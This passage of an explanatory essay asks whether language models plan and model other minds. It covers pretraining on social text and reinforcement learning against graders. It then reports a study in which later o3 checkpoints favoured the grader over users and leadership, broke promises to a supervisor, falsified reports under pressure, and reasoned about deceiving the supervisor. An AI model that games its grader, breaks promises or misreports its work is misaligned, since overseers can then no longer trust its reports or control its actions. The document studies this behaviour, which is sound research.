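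The plan is simple, though, and covers only about one line. The main evidence that the model compares options is that two candidate words are active at the same time. Rhyming is also not an especially social skill, since it depends on sounds and meanings rather than on anyone's beliefs. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been trained further after pretraining, so the experiment does not show that pretraining produced the ability.

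Language models can also plan in words. People write itineraries, proofs and repair procedures in which they list options and reject some, and a model that imitates such text can do the same before it answers. The model then compares options in the generated text, where anyone can read the comparison, and the network itself may need only good habits for choosing the next sentence.

### Does social text matter more than other text?

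To test the second-hand argument, researchers would have to vary the social content of the training text while keeping the amount of text the same. No published pretraining experiment appears to have done so. Hu and colleagues propose a version of this test, training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe".

*Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) reports the closest experiment, in which five copies of a pretrained model received further training on generated stories. The share of stories that raised at least one question requiring theory of mind was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on the copy. A high share was crucial to good results on a separate false-belief benchmark, as one would expect from practice on similar material. All five copies had already been trained on an enormous amount of social text, and the test did not measure planning.

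A more informative experiment would pretrain one copy of a network on fiction, letters and conversation, and another on the same amount of code, mathematics and technical manuals. Researchers would then train both copies to solve route-finding puzzles written as text and look for internal plans. If the copy trained on conversation learned to plan more readily, that would suggest that it had developed mechanisms for modelling people that it could reuse for planning. The opposite result would suggest that networks learn planning better from technical text.

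### Training on judgments

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on judgments of its own outputs. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains to get high scores from that network. In another, a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The expected reward is

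J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y to request x, and r(x, y) is the grader's score. In the pretraining loss, people had already chosen the text. Here the model chooses y, so what it produces affects what happens to it in training. When a task has several steps, its first actions also determine the situation it faces later.

Understanding the grader can now help a model, much as understanding a companion helps an animal. Unlike a companion, a grader that stays fixed is formally part of the environment, like a frozen opponent, and the task doesn't require the model to represent it as a mind. But developers repair graders when they notice models exploiting them, so graders do adapt, though far more slowly than the opponents that language models meet in self-play. A model trained on text about exams, inspectors and bosses has also already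 learned a good deal about what it means to be judged.

### o3 and its grader

As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that follows their intentions will behave the same as one that does whatever earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which these beliefs affect behaviour.

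They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained the model on them until it treated their contents as facts. One copy of the model learned that the grader favours one way of writing a loop in Python and that users favour another. A second copy learned the reverse. If G is the grader, D the other party, f a coding style and ¬f its alternative, the measure is

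gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is how often the copy uses style f. For example, if the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against users is important. Without the conflict, a model that wanted to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users liked it too.

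The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Testing every pair in both directions with each feature took 36 trained copies of each version. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

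In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
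| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions the model also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore usually broke its promise when it thought leadership demanded honesty and the grader rewarded results. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

To check their method, the researchers trained models to please one party and tested whether the gap identified that party. It mostly did, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers also examined models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

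The main result is good evidence that beliefs about the grader had more influence late in this run than early on. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because all four versions come from one run and an attempt to find the same trend in the open model Olmo 3 failed. The trend in o3 was strong in short programming tasks and the promise test, but smaller and less certain in longer coding exercises. The researchers found that none of the alternative explanations they checked accounted for the change, including the possibility that later versions had simply absorbed the documents better.

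The experiment does not separate the effect of social text from that of other training text. The late version may have learned what graders are during pretraining and learned to act on that knowledge during reinforcement learning, but no one trained a comparable model without the human text to test this.

A model could be sensitive to its grader's preferences without planning, by following a rule such as "use the style that scores well". Højmark and colleagues cite internal measurements that give some evidence of more than rule-following. Using probes, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

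The written reasoning of the late version of o3 comes closest to matching the definition of planning. In one example that the researchers selected, the model considered admitting that it could not finish the task, predicted that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and decided to make the promise and break it. It compared two courses of action by their consequences, with the grader's verdict as the objective. This objective would be available in every task that has a grader, whereas a character's goal in a novel lasts only as long as the text. However, written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused an action, and researchers have not yet traced such a comparison inside the network the way they traced box routes in Sokoban.
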